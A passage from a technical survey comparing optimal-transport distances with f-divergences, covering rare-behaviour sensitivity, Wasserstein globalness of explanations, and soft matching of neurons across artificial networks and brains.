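Statistical estimation also depends on invariant divergences. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a model, minimizes KL divergence from the data to the model, and under standard conditions no method is more accurate in large samples. Amari and Matsuda (2020), in *Wasserstein Statistics in One-dimensional Location-Scale Model*, instead minimized transport cost, for distributions on a line with an unknown centre and width. Their estimates converge to the true values and reach the best possible accuracy when the distribution is Gaussian.

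### Rare behaviours

Suppose one model produces a behaviour with probability 0.001, a second model never does, and the two are otherwise alike. The KL divergence from the first model to the second is infinite, but in the other direction it is about 0.001. Total variation is 0.001, and $W_1$ is 0.001 times the average distance between the rare behaviour and the second model's behaviours. So small a $W_1$ understates the difference between the models if the rare behaviour is serious, such as leaking a password.

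The infinite divergence means that a single leaked password would prove which model produced the output, although we would need about 1,000 outputs on average to see one. The divergence would also be infinite if the leak were replaced by a harmless typing error, so it doesn't measure severity. If the second model also leaks passwords, but only once in a million outputs, the divergence falls from infinity to about 0.006.

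Transport can give rare behaviours more weight if the ground metric places them far from everything else. Gibbs and Su repeat an example by Richard Dudley in which a share $1/n$ of the mass lies at distance $n$ from the rest, which is at zero. As $n$ grows, the total variation distance from a distribution with all its mass at zero goes to zero, but $W_1$ is always 1. A behaviour with probability 0.001 therefore has to lie at distance 1,000 to add as much to $W_1$ as moving all the mass by one unit. Raising the order $p$ also gives rare behaviours more weight. At $p=2$ the distance in the password example is 0.032 times the ground distance, because $W_2$ takes a square root (this assumes the ground distance is the same for all the mass that moves).

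But this only works for behaviours the researcher thought of in advance. KL divergence can expose an unforeseen behaviour if it appears in the data. For safety testing, I would therefore not replace a divergence with transport, and I would count dangerous behaviours separately whichever I used.

### Distributions with no items in common

When two distributions share no items, as with P and Q or P and R, every f-divergence takes a fixed value, whether the items are neighbours or far apart. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, argue that a metric based on the underlying space measures distance better in such cases. Their definition makes all the divergences infinite here, including total variation, but the conclusion is the same. A fixed value also gives a training algorithm no direction for improvement.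 De Palma and colleagues describe this as a problem for early generative adversarial networks, which learn to imitate data by competing against a second network. They report that a Wasserstein loss eased the problem.

In *On the Information Processing of One-Dimensional Wasserstein Distances with Finite Samples*, Jang, Won and colleagues (2025) tested how much information transport distances and divergences retain. They simulated pairs of random event sequences that differed in how often events occurred and how far one sequence was shifted in time. Jensen-Shannon divergence rose steeply for small shifts and stopped rising once the shift reached 1, while the transport distance kept growing.

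They then trained a small neural network to recover the differences from ten transport costs, or from ten Jensen-Shannon values calculated in separate time bins. The transport costs explained 99% of the variance in the size of the shift, and the Jensen-Shannon values explained 70%. For the two rate differences, the transport costs explained about 82% of the variance in each, and the Jensen-Shannon values explained 64% and 68%. Transport was better even at the kind of difference that divergences are supposed to detect. Some of its advantage may come from the binning, which discards the exact event times that the transport costs used. The test also covers only events on a line, where nearness in time is an obvious ground metric.

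### Where the two families meet

We can also define $W_1$ without a transport plan, as the largest possible gap between the averages of a function $h$ under the two distributions. The values of $h$ at any two items can differ by no more than the ground distance between them. For P, Q and R, we can take $h$ to be the number of bits in the minority, which is 0 for 0000 and 1111, 1 for 0001 and 1110, and 2 for 0011 and 1100. Its averages under P, Q and R are 0, 1 and 2, and the gaps between them match the earlier transport distances. Total variation has the same form, except that $h$ can be any function with values between 0 and 1, however sharply it changes between neighbours.

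Sriperumbudur and colleagues call all measures of this form integral probability metrics. They prove that total variation, up to a constant factor, is the only one that is also an f-divergence, apart from trivial cases such as a distance that is always zero. So $W_1$ is an f-divergence only when every pair of different items is equally far apart. The theorem doesn't cover $W_p$ with $p > 1$, but the same condition is necessary there. If two distributions are each concentrated on a single item, and the items are different, an f-divergence always takes the same value, while $W_p$ equals the ground distance between the items.

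Although the families barely overlap, each limits the other. Let $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest ground distances between different items in a finite set. Gibbs and Su give the bounds

$$d_{\min}\,\mathrm{TV}(a,b)\ \le\ W_1(a,b)\ \le\ d_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(a,b),$$

and *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) reviews similar bounds for other orders. The earlier bounds for Hamming distance are the case $d_{\min}=1$ and $d_{\max}=n$. If the largest ground distance is only 1.2 times the smallest, $W_1$ is within 20% of a multiple of total variation, and a sophisticated ground metric has achieved very little. This is a real risk with activation vectors, since random vectors in many dimensions tend to be almost equally far apart. It is worth looking at the spread of the ground distances before computing any transport.

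Pinsker's inequality connects total variation to KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(a,b)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)}.$$

*Transport Inequalities. A Survey* (2010) presents it as a statement about transport under the 0/1 metric. Marton's inequality, which appeared earlier as a bound on Hamming transport, extends it from one symbol to strings of $n$ symbols when the positions of $b$ are independent. The proof builds a transport plan one position at a time:

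1. Given the symbols of $a$ so far, pair the next symbol of $a$ with the next symbol of $b$ so that they differ as rarely as possible. Since the positions of $b$ are independent, its next symbol has the same distribution whatever came before.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, the chance of a mismatch at this position is at most the square root of half the KL divergence at this position.
3. The divergences at the $n$ positions add up, on average, to $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)$. A sum of $n$ square roots is largest when the terms are equal, so the expected number of mismatches is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac n2\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)}$.

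*Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) gives a general version of this step from one position to many. The bound from Marton's inequality is $\sqrt n$ times smaller than the one from Pinsker's inequality and $d_{\max}$. With 1,000 positions and a total KL divergence of 0.02, the bound on the average number of changed symbols falls from 100 to about 3. Under these conditions, a small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small Hamming distance, but the converse fails, as the rare behaviour showed.

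### Wasserstein Globalness

Hill, Bone and colleagues (2025) chose transport over divergences in *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* because transport is sensitive to distance. They study methods that explain a model's individual predictions, either by giving each input feature an importance score (attribution) or by marking relevant features with a 1 and the rest with a 0 (selection). Running such a method on a whole dataset produces a distribution of explanations. Wasserstein Globalness measures how alike the explanations are by the distance $W_p$ between this distribution and a baseline in which explanations are spread as evenly as possible. Dividing by the score of a single explanation repeated for every input is meant to put the result between 0 and 1.

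Hill and colleagues require six properties of any such score:

- It is never negative.
- It changes continuously with the distribution of explanations.
- It is convex, so a mixture of two distributions scores no more than the weighted average of their scores.
- It is zero only for the baseline (after centring, in the case of attributions).
- Some distribution with a single explanation has the highest possible score.
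- It is unchanged by isometries of the explanations, but not by every one-to-one relabelling.

The user chooses the ground metric and the baseline to suit the explanations:

| Explanations | Ground metric | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | Euclidean distance | Uniform over a ball |
| Selected features | Hamming distance | Uniform over all binary codes |
| Rankings of features | Kendall's tau distance | Uniform over all rankings |

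A case with four features shows what the metric adds. With selected features, order 1 and no rescaling, the scores are as follows:

| Explanations | Globalness | KL from baseline | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0000 | 2 | ln 16 | 0.94 |
| Half 0000, half 0001 | 1.5 | ln 8 | 0.88 |
| Half 0000, half 1111 | 1.25 | ln 8 | 0.88 |

A random 4-bit code differs from 0000 in two positions on average, which gives the 2 in the first row. In the second row, the last bit is already evenly distributed, so only the other three bits need changing. In the third row, each baseline code can be matched with the nearer of 0000 and 1111. Two codes are at distance 0, eight at distance 1 and six at distance 2, which averages 1.25. KL divergence is the same for both mixtures, and so is total variation, although the explanations differ by one feature in the first mixture and by all four in the second.

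The average distance between pairs of explanations also separates the two mixtures, with values of 0.5 and 2. But it depends only on how often each bit is on, so it is also 2 for the uniform baseline and cannot distinguish two opposite explanations from sixteen evenly spread ones. Transport can distinguish them, which is a reason to accept the extra computation.

### The test of invariance

Hill and colleagues illustrate the last of their six properties with one-dimensional explanations, half of them clustered around 3 and half around −12. They transform these explanations in three ways and compare the scores:

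| Transformation | Globalness | Entropy | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 2.09 | 29.4 | 0.71 |
| Reflection | 0.43 | 2.09 | 10.0 | 0.71 |
| Translation by 12 | 0.43 | 2.09 | 29.5 | 0.71 |
| Absolute value | 0.60 | 2.09 | undefined | 0.71 |

Taking absolute values moves one cluster from −12 to 12, so the clusters are 9 apart instead of 15. Globalness rises from 0.43 to 0.60, as it should when explanations become more alike. Entropy and total variation do not change, because the clusters still don't overlap and the heights of the distribution stay the same.

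The KL column contains an error. The baseline is symmetric about zero, so reflecting the explanations cannot change their divergence from it. The printed numbers fit if the reflection and translation entries were swapped and the baseline ran from about −18.7 to 18.7, instead of the stated −30 to 30. Hill and colleagues measured the divergence from the baseline to the explanations, which gives huge values wherever explanations are scarce. In the opposite direction, it is about 1.5 in all four rows. Correcting the entries would not change the main result, since globalness is still the only score in the table that is unchanged by both isometries and changed by folding. However, translation doesn't change globalness because the explanations are centred first, and centring would also make KL divergence unaffected by translation.

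Reordering the features in every explanation is an isometry under all three metrics, so it should not change a score. The paper also mistakenly describes this reordering as not an isometry, and criticizes entropy and divergences because they do not change under it. The proof in the appendix instead permutes whole explanations. This is the relabelling argument from the start of this section, and it does show that entropy and divergences can stay the same under a transformation that is not an isometry.

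### Limits of the axioms

The proof that isometries don't change globalness requires a baseline that they don't change either. The three suggested baselines meet this condition, but the method also allows baselines that don't. Suppose a user thinks explanations should be sparse and chooses a baseline that selects each of four features with probability 0.1. At order 1, an explainer that always gives 0000 then has a globalness of 0.4, while one that always gives 1111 has a globalness of 3.6, even though flipping every bit is an isometry.

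The score is not convex at order 2, the order Hill and colleagues use in their experiments. Their proof treats the square root of an average as the average of the square roots. On four bits, the uniform baseline scores 0 and a single explanation scores 2.24. If the score were convex, an even mixture of the two would score at most 1.12, but it scores 1.20. This is easy to fix because the squared score is convex.

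Centring causes a more awkward problem for attributions. With two features and a baseline disc of radius $k$, centring moves any single explanation to the centre of the disc, where it scores $0.71k$ at order 2. Two equally common explanations at opposite edges of the disc are already centred, and they score $0.81k$. A method that gives two opposed explanations therefore scores higher than one that always gives the same explanation, and the rescaled score of the first method is 1.14, which is outside the intended range.

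For selected features, the uniform baseline is a poor reference when explanations are short. Suppose a method always selects exactly one of 100 features, choosing each equally often, which is as varied as a one-feature method can be. At order 1 its score is 49, compared with 50 for a method that always selects the same feature, so the rescaled score is 0.98. Nearly all of the distance arises because baseline codes select about 50 features. A baseline restricted to codes of the right length would make more sense and would still be symmetric under reordering the features.

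### What the experiments show

Hill and colleagues took explanations for 1,000 images from each of three datasets and added them one class at a time. Globalness generally fell as they added classes, most clearly for methods whose explanations were varied to begin with. It stayed at 1 for SAGE, which gives one explanation for the whole dataset. Smoothing, which averages each explanation over noisy copies of the input, raised globalness, and heavy smoothing brought it close to 1. These results confirm that the score reflects diversity in cases where the answer is fairly obvious, but they don't show that transport was necessary, because Hill and colleagues didn't run entropy or divergences on the same explanations.

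The score also depends on the radius of the baseline ball, which Hill and colleagues set to the length of the longest explanation from any method compared. Adding one method with large importance scores can therefore change every other method's score. In tests on synthetic explanations and on a 54-question survey about divorce, a larger radius raised the scores on average but did not change the methods' ranking. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one study than across studies.

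The main proposed use is choosing between methods that are equally faithful to the model. One measure of faithfulness is how quickly the model's original predictions return when all of an input's features are hidden and then revealed, most important first. On MNIST's handwritten digits, four methods scored between 98.1 and 98.2, a gap smaller than the standard errors. Hill and colleagues recommend the most global of the four, a smoothed gradient method, because they consider a simpler account preferable when accuracy is equal.

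Their synthetic dataset shows why globalness should come second to accuracy. It has two clusters of equal size, and a different feature separates the classes in each, so the correct explanations are known. Across 50 random perturbations of the data, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path to the input, was the most accurate method and came closest to the low globalness of the correct explanations. SAGE gives every point the same explanation, so it had the highest possible globalness but low accuracy, since it could be right about at most one cluster.

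## Matching neurons by their responses

The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so matching them across networks has to rely on their responses. In 2023, Khosla and Williams defined the soft matching distance for this purpose, which transports the neurons of one layer onto those of another.

Khosla and Williams wanted to measure the extent to which one network's tuning curves recur in another. They cite a 2020 forerunner in which Li, Grandvalet and colleagues used optimal transport for a different purpose, to transfer representations between deep networks.

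### The soft matching distance

Let $x_1,\dots,x_{N_x}$ be the tuning curves of one layer and $y_1,\dots,y_{N_y}$ those of the other, all recorded on the same inputs. Each neuron has an equal share of its layer's mass, so a transport plan $P$ has to satisfy

$$P_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j P_{ij}=\frac1{N_x},\qquad \sum_i P_{ij}=\frac1{N_y}.$$

The cost of a pair is the squared Euclidean distance between the two curves, and the soft matching distance is

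$$d(X,Y)=\Big(\min_P \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

This is the Wasserstein distance of order 2 with Euclidean distance as the ground metric. For the earlier networks with two and three units it is $\sqrt{4/3}\approx 1.15$.

The soft matching distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality because it is a Wasserstein distance. It is zero whenever two layers have the same distribution of tuning curves, even if their widths differ. For example, duplicating every neuron in a layer produces a new layer at distance zero from the original. Strictly speaking, then, soft matching is a metric on distributions of tuning curves, not on layers.

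When both layers have $N$ neurons, some optimal plan is a one-to-one matching, or permutation. Multiplying a plan by $N$ gives a nonnegative table whose rows and columns each sum to 1, and by the Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem, the corners of the set of such tables are exactly the permutations. The transport cost is linear in the plan, so it has a minimum at a corner. For layers of equal size, $d$ equals $1/\sqrt N$ times the one-to-one matching distance that Williams and colleagues proposed in 2021, which is the smallest Euclidean distance between the two tables of responses over all reorderings of one table's columns.

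Most of the experiments use correlations instead of distances. Expanding the square gives $\|x_i-y_j\|^2=\|x_i\|^2+\|y_j\|^2-2\,x_i\cdot y_j$. The marginals fix each neuron's mass, so the first two terms add the same amount to the cost of every plan, and the best plan is the one that maximizes the inner products. If we subtract each neuron's mean response and scale its curve to length 1, the inner product is the Pearson correlation $r_{ij}$. The soft matching score is then

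$$s(X,Y)=\max_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,r_{ij},\qquad\text{with}\quad d^2=2(1-s).$$

For layers of equal width, the score is the average correlation between matched neurons. It can be negative, although Khosla and Williams describe it as lying between 0 and 1. For example, two single-neuron networks with opposite responses score −1.

Scaling the responses changes the ground metric, and so changes which neurons count as different. If one neuron always responds exactly twice as strongly as another, the correlation distance between them is zero, but the Euclidean distance is not. Scaling keeps the neurons with the largest responses from dominating the result, but it also gives a neuron that barely responds as much influence as any other. Correlation is undefined for a neuron whose response never varies.

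A simpler method pairs each neuron with its most similar counterpart and averages the correlations. Khosla and Williams call this semi-matching, after a 2015 analysis by Li, Yosinski and colleagues. In their example of how it fails, networks X and Y have three neurons each, no neuron in X is correlated with any neuron in Y, and network Z contains copies of all six. Semi-matching gives X and Z a score of 1, and Y and Z the same, but gives X and Y a score of 0. A wide enough layer can therefore look similar to everything. Under soft matching, some of X's mass must also go to the three neurons of Z that X lacks, so X and Z score 0.5, as do Y and Z.

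### Rotating a two-neuron network

Popular measures of representational similarity ignore rotations of the activation space. The table shows what this leaves out, using a two-neuron network X and a network Y whose responses are those of X rotated by 45 degrees. It lists each neuron's responses to four images, minus that neuron's average.

| Image | X1 | X2 | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
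| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Procrustes distance is the Euclidean distance between the two tables after the best possible rotation or reflection of one of them:

$$d_{\text{Proc}}(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\|X-YQ\|_F .$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. If the layers have different widths, one option is to pad the narrower table with zeros. Rotating Y back by 45 degrees recovers X exactly, so the distance is 0.

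Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *ReSi* (2024) lists among the most commonly used measures, compares how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, give the linear version for centred responses as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

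In the example, the numerator is 8 and the denominator is $\sqrt8\times\sqrt8$, so CKA is 1, its maximum. Linear predictivity is also 1. This measure fits an unconstrained linear map from one network's responses to the other's and reports the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

Soft matching gives a different answer, with a distance of 1.08 and a score of 0.71. The best plan pairs X1 with Y1 and X2 with Y2, each at a squared distance of 1.17. The other pairing is worse because the squared distance is also 1.17 from X2 to Y1 but 6.83 from X1 to Y2. The score is below 1 because X1 and X2 each respond to only two of the images, while Y1 and Y2 respond to all four. After a rotation of 90 degrees, one neuron has an exact match and the other has an exact opposite, so the score is 0. Soft matching therefore treats a neuron with inverted responses as a complete mismatch, even though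 a later layer could undo the inversion with a minus sign.

Khosla and Williams show the same effect in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Many of its 64 filters detect edges, but after a random rotation almost none do. The two sets of filters are still equivalent under Procrustes distance and CKA.

Whether such a difference matters depends on the network's next operation. If it is linear, its weights can absorb any rotation. A ReLU, however, acts on each unit separately, so it singles out the axes of the activation space. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) makes this argument precise. ReLU outputs are never negative, and a rotation that keeps all non-negative responses non-negative can have no negative entries. Its rows are orthogonal, so no two of them can have a positive entry in the same column, and the rotation must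 therefore be a permutation.

The proof assumes that the responses fill the whole non-negative region, or at least that each unit sometimes fires alone. If all units are always strongly active together, a small rotation keeps every response positive. The argument is therefore strongest for layers with sparse activity.

### Do trained networks share their axes?

Khosla and Williams tested whether networks converge on similar neurons or only on similar geometry. They compared image classifiers that differed in random initialization, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training dataset (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100). They gradually rotated one network's responses away from the original axes and recomputed the soft matching score. If the axes were arbitrary, a random rotation would not change the score on average. The score fell as the rotation increased, in early and late layers and in all three kinds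 of comparison.

Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test on four larger architectures. For each, they trained two networks on ImageNet from different random starting points and matched the channels of each convolutional layer, using the response at the centre of the image grid. The table shows the range of average correlations across layers.

| Architecture | Original axes | Rotated axes | Advantage of original axes |
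|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% |

The ResNet18 percentages make sense as increases from the rotated score to the score on the original axes. Kapoor and colleagues call them drops, but a positive score cannot drop by 202% and remain positive. In the most affected ResNet18 layer, rotation removed about two thirds of the score. The effect was smaller on CIFAR100, where scores on the original axes ranged from 3% lower to 64% higher than the rotated scores.

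These results rule out a random rotation between the axes of two convolutional networks, but they are weaker evidence that each neuron has its own counterpart. Suppose two networks have two neurons each, and all four neurons track image brightness. Every pairing then has a correlation of 1. Rotating one network by 90 degrees inverts one of its neurons, and the score falls to 0, even though no neuron had any individual tuning. Some of the drop in real networks may likewise come from responses that most neurons share. Comparing the best matching with a random pairing of the same unrotated neurons would show how much of the drop comes from these shared responses.

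Kapoor and colleagues trained several copies of one vision transformer from different starting points and compared the vector that summarizes the image at each layer. Here, however, original and rotated axes gave statistically indistinguishable scores. The researchers suggest this is because transformers use GELU instead of ReLU and because the layer before the output often has no nonlinearity. The second reason is more convincing, because GELU, like ReLU, acts on each unit separately. The summary vector belongs to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and no unit-by-unit nonlinearity acts directly on that total. A low soft matching score between two residual streams may therefore mean only that they use different axes.

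Khosla and Williams used the Natural Scenes Dataset to compare four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Linear predictivity was similar for convolutional networks and transformers, and for the brain's ventral stream (which supports object recognition) and two other visual pathways. Under soft matching, convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than transformers did, and all four classifiers matched the ventral stream better than the other pathways. The choice of axes cannot easily explain the difference between pathways, because each network was compared with all of them. But transformers could score lower than convolutional networks because their axes are arbitrary, even if both contain the same information.

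Comparisons between people avoid this problem. Kapoor and colleagues matched the brain responses of four people and found that soft matching did almost as well as Procrustes alignment, so rotations added little. They used fMRI data, which record voxels (small blocks of tissue that contain very many neurons), so the result shows that voxels correspond across people but is weaker evidence about single neurons. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to several types of neural data. They found consistent axes between individuals, between artificial networks, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also found that these axes need fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring than the alternatives.

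### Soft matching against its rivals

A permutation is a special kind of rotation or reflection, which is a special kind of linear map. On the data used for fitting, linear prediction must therefore fit at least as well as Procrustes alignment, which must fit at least as well as a one-to-one matching. Because this order is guaranteed, the size of each gap on new inputs is more informative.

Kapoor and colleagues measured these gaps with five-fold cross-validation over inputs. In convolutional networks, vision transformers and the Pythia-160m language model, linear prediction was only slightly better than Procrustes alignment, so rotation alone captures most of what a linear map can recover from a second copy of the same network. Matching individual neurons gave lower correlations, though they were still substantial in convolutional networks. In the image networks, all three measures were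 highest in early layers and declined with depth.

In the brain data, by contrast, linear prediction performed much better than Procrustes alignment. Aligning one person's voxels with another's may require stretching as well as rotation, or the boundaries of the brain regions may not match exactly across people.

Wu and colleagues ran a broader benchmark on 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method, then tested how well each measure separates the families. Their main statistic, $d'$, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the two sets of similarities.

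| Measure | How it compares two networks | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | correlates the dissimilarities between inputs | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | compares the similarities between inputs | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | matches neurons | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | rotates or reflects one network | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | fits any linear map | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | finds correlated directions, weighted by importance | 1.55 |
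| SVCCA | finds correlated directions among the largest ones | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit a map between networks, the strictest, soft matching, was best at telling model families apart. It was still slightly behind RSA (representational similarity analysis) and CKA, which don't match neurons, so this task does not require information about individual neurons. On fMRI data from ten visual regions in four people, measures based on tuning or on the geometry of the inputs again separated the regions better than linear prediction did. Combining the similarity graphs from all the measures raised $d'$ for the vision models to 12.42, which suggests that the measures capture partly different information.

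The benchmark gives higher scores to measures that separate families, so a good measure would lose points for not separating two families that had learned the same representation. For transformers, soft matching may also be separating families by their arbitrary axes. Khosla co-authored this benchmark and the other tests of soft matching described here, so replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

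### Leaving neurons unmatched

Soft matching has to match every neuron's full share of mass, even if the neuron is inactive, noisy or found in only one network. These forced matches raise the distance and can displace good matches elsewhere in the plan.

In reply, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, relax the marginals. They choose a share $s$ of the mass, between 0 and 1, and find the cheapest plan that moves exactly this much:

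$$\sum_j P_{ij}\le\frac1{N_x},\qquad \sum_i P_{ij}\le\frac1{N_y},\qquad \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}=s .$$

The parameter $s$ directly sets how much mass is left unmatched, whereas the penalty in unbalanced transport only discourages unmatched mass. A solver can add a dummy neuron to each side to absorb this mass. The default cost is cosine distance, and squared Euclidean distance gave the same conclusions.

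Choosing $s$ is difficult. Kapoor and colleagues compute the cost for many values and pick the elbow of the curve, where the slope changes most sharply. In the earlier two-to-three example, two thirds of the mass can move at zero cost, but the elbow is at five sixths, because A1 matches B2 fairly well and A2 matches it poorly. The elbow therefore marks a change in match quality, not necessarily the point where the perfect matches run out. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the rule becomes unreliable when the curve is smooth, and leave the choice of $s$ to the user.

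Their first simulation has 100 pairs of corresponding neurons, plus 20 neurons of pure noise in one network and 90 in the other. Only 100 of the larger network's 190 neurons have a true partner, so at most 53% of the mass can move between true partners. The elbow was at 47%, and the transport plan left out the noise neurons.

A second simulation compares how closely two models match a reference network of 100 neurons. Model A has counterparts of all 100, plus 60 noise neurons. Model B has 100 neurons, 80 of which have counterparts in the reference. Model B scores higher under ordinary soft matching (0.415 against 0.339), but model A scores higher under partial soft matching (0.715 against 0.645).

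Kapoor and colleagues call model A the correct answer, which is right if the 60 extra neurons are recording artefacts. If they are working parts of the model, there is a reasonable case for preferring model B, as soft matching does, because 80% of model B's neurons correspond to something in the reference, compared with 62.5% of model A's. Partial matching measures how good the best correspondences are, so anyone who wants to know how much of a network those correspondences cover also has to report $s$.

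On real brain data, the voxels that partial matching left out tended to be unreliable, meaning their responses varied when the same person saw the same image again. The method doesn't use these repeat measurements, so they provide an independent check. Kapoor and colleagues also pooled the voxels of two visual regions, matched them between two people, and counted how often a voxel's partner lay in the corresponding region. Partial matching was more precise than soft matching for all 15 pairs of regions, though by at most one percentage point in ten of them. The largest gain, from 83% to 97%, came from matching only 42% of the mass.

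A much simpler method, which discards every voxel below a reliability threshold of 0.3 and then uses ordinary soft matching, did about as well as partial matching. It was the most precise method for eight of the 15 pairs, while partial matching was clearly best for six. Unlike partial matching, however, thresholding needs repeated measurements. It also doesn't help with artificial networks, which usually give the same response every time.

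For two ResNet-18 networks, Kapoor and colleagues compared partial matching with a greedy search that removes one neuron at a time and solves the whole transport problem again after each trial. When both methods discarded the same number of neurons, the remaining ones were almost equally well aligned, although partial matching solves the problem only once. Ranking neurons by their correlations under the ordinary soft matching plan did much worse. Discarding the worst matches is bound to raise the average, so the images that most excite each neuron are more informative. In the examples shown, these images were nearly identical for well-matched neurons from the two networks and different for poorly matched ones. Rotation also lowered the score at every value of $s$, including among the best-matched neurons.

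Partial matching can violate the triangle inequality, as the networks X, Y and Z from the semi-matching example show. With $s=0.5$, X matches half of its mass to exact copies of its neurons in Z, and so does Y. The distances from X to Z and from Z to Y are therefore both zero, but the distance from X to Y is positive. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues present their distance as a comparison tool, not a metric. They point to a variant of partial transport, published by Raghvendra and colleagues in 2024, that satisfies the triangle inequality and would suit tasks such as clustering.

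### Matching layers and neurons together

The comparisons so far have been between single layers. To compare whole networks, researchers usually match each layer of one network to the most similar layer of the other. This can match several layers to the same layer and leave others without a match, and the result depends on which network comes first.

Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, solve a transport problem over the layers as well:

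1. For every pair of layers, one from each network, they compute the cost of the best soft matching between the neurons, using correlation distance.
2. They use these costs as the ground costs between layers. Each of $L$ layers in one network has mass $1/L$, each of $K$ layers in the other has mass $1/K$, and a second transport plan moves the mass between them.

When two networks have the same number of layers, an optimal plan matches the layers one to one. When one network has two layers and the other has three, each layer of the shallower network has to split its mass or share a target. The total cost summarizes the whole comparison in a single number. This cost isn't quite a metric, because correlation distance violates the triangle inequality, but using the soft matching distance as the ground cost and taking $W_1$ or $W_2$ over the layers would give a metric.

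Shah and Khosla tested the plans by reconstructing each neuron's responses to new inputs from its partners' responses, weighted by both plans. They then computed the correlation between the reconstructed and actual responses. The table compares the results with those from matching each layer separately.

| Networks compared | Pairs | Multi-level | Layer by layer | Pairs where multi-level was better |
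|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 6 | 0.383 to 0.558 | 0.346 to 0.524 | 6 |
| Visual cortex of two people | 6 | 0.197 to 0.244 | 0.199 to 0.245 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 10 | 0.149 to 0.588 | 0.180 to 0.624 | 5 |
| Vision transformers, with rotation | 10 | 0.580 to 0.850 | 0.283 to 0.596 | 10 |

The controls suggest that much of the improvement for language models comes from blending several layers. When Shah and Khosla randomly reassigned the blends to the wrong layers, the reconstructions were still better than layer-by-layer matching in four of the six pairs. When they kept only the strongest partner for each layer, the reconstructions were worse than layer-by-layer matching in all six. The correct blends beat the random ones every time, by 0.009 to 0.048, so the layer plan carries some information.

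Linear prediction reached correlations of 0.69 to 0.85 on the same language models. A linear map can therefore recover much of what these models share, even though it doesn't lie along the same axes, as we would expect if the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary.

In the brain comparison, the two networks are two people's visual systems and the layers are seven brain regions. Multi-level transport matched every region to the same region in the other person, lowering the correlation by at most 0.003. Layer-by-layer matching did not always do so, but it scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that the matched regions are in perfect order. Random assignment reduced the correlations to between 0.109 and 0.135, so the choice of region matters a great deal here.

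For vision transformers, Shah and Khosla added a version that also fits a rotation between each pair of layers. Its correlations were far higher, which fits the earlier finding that these networks don't share axes. The comparison with layer-by-layer matching is less meaningful here, because that baseline seems to have failed when rotations were included. Its ordering score was exactly 0.50 for all ten pairs, the value that results when every layer is matched to the first or last layer of the other network. In three of the pairs, it also did worse than layer-by-layer matching without rotation, in one case by 0.34. A likely cause is that it matches layers by squared error, which depends on the scale of the activations as well as their pattern.

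The same construction can have more levels. Shah and Khosla took 154 checkpoints from each of two training runs of Pythia-14M, a small public language model. They used the multi-level cost between two checkpoints as the ground cost for a third transport problem. The plan mostly paired checkpoints from similar stages of training, while matching each checkpoint separately showed no clear pattern.

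## Matching sparse autoencoder latents

Soft matching compares individual neurons, which may be the wrong unit. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a cat. This scheme works as long as few features are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, two networks could represent exactly the same features with neurons that don't correspond at all.

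Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much superposition lowers the soft matching score. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If each neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and each neuron in the other mixes $n$ features equally, then matched neurons correlate at only $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.58 for three features. Superposition also lowers scores from measures that don't match neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives formulas showing this for RSA, linear CKA and linear regression on raw activations, even when the features are identical.

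### From neurons to latents

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which appeared earlier as a source of binary codes, try to undo the mixing. For an input $x$ whose activity at some layer is $a(x)$, an SAE computes an approximation

$$a(x)\approx b+\sum_j h_j(x)\,d_j .$$

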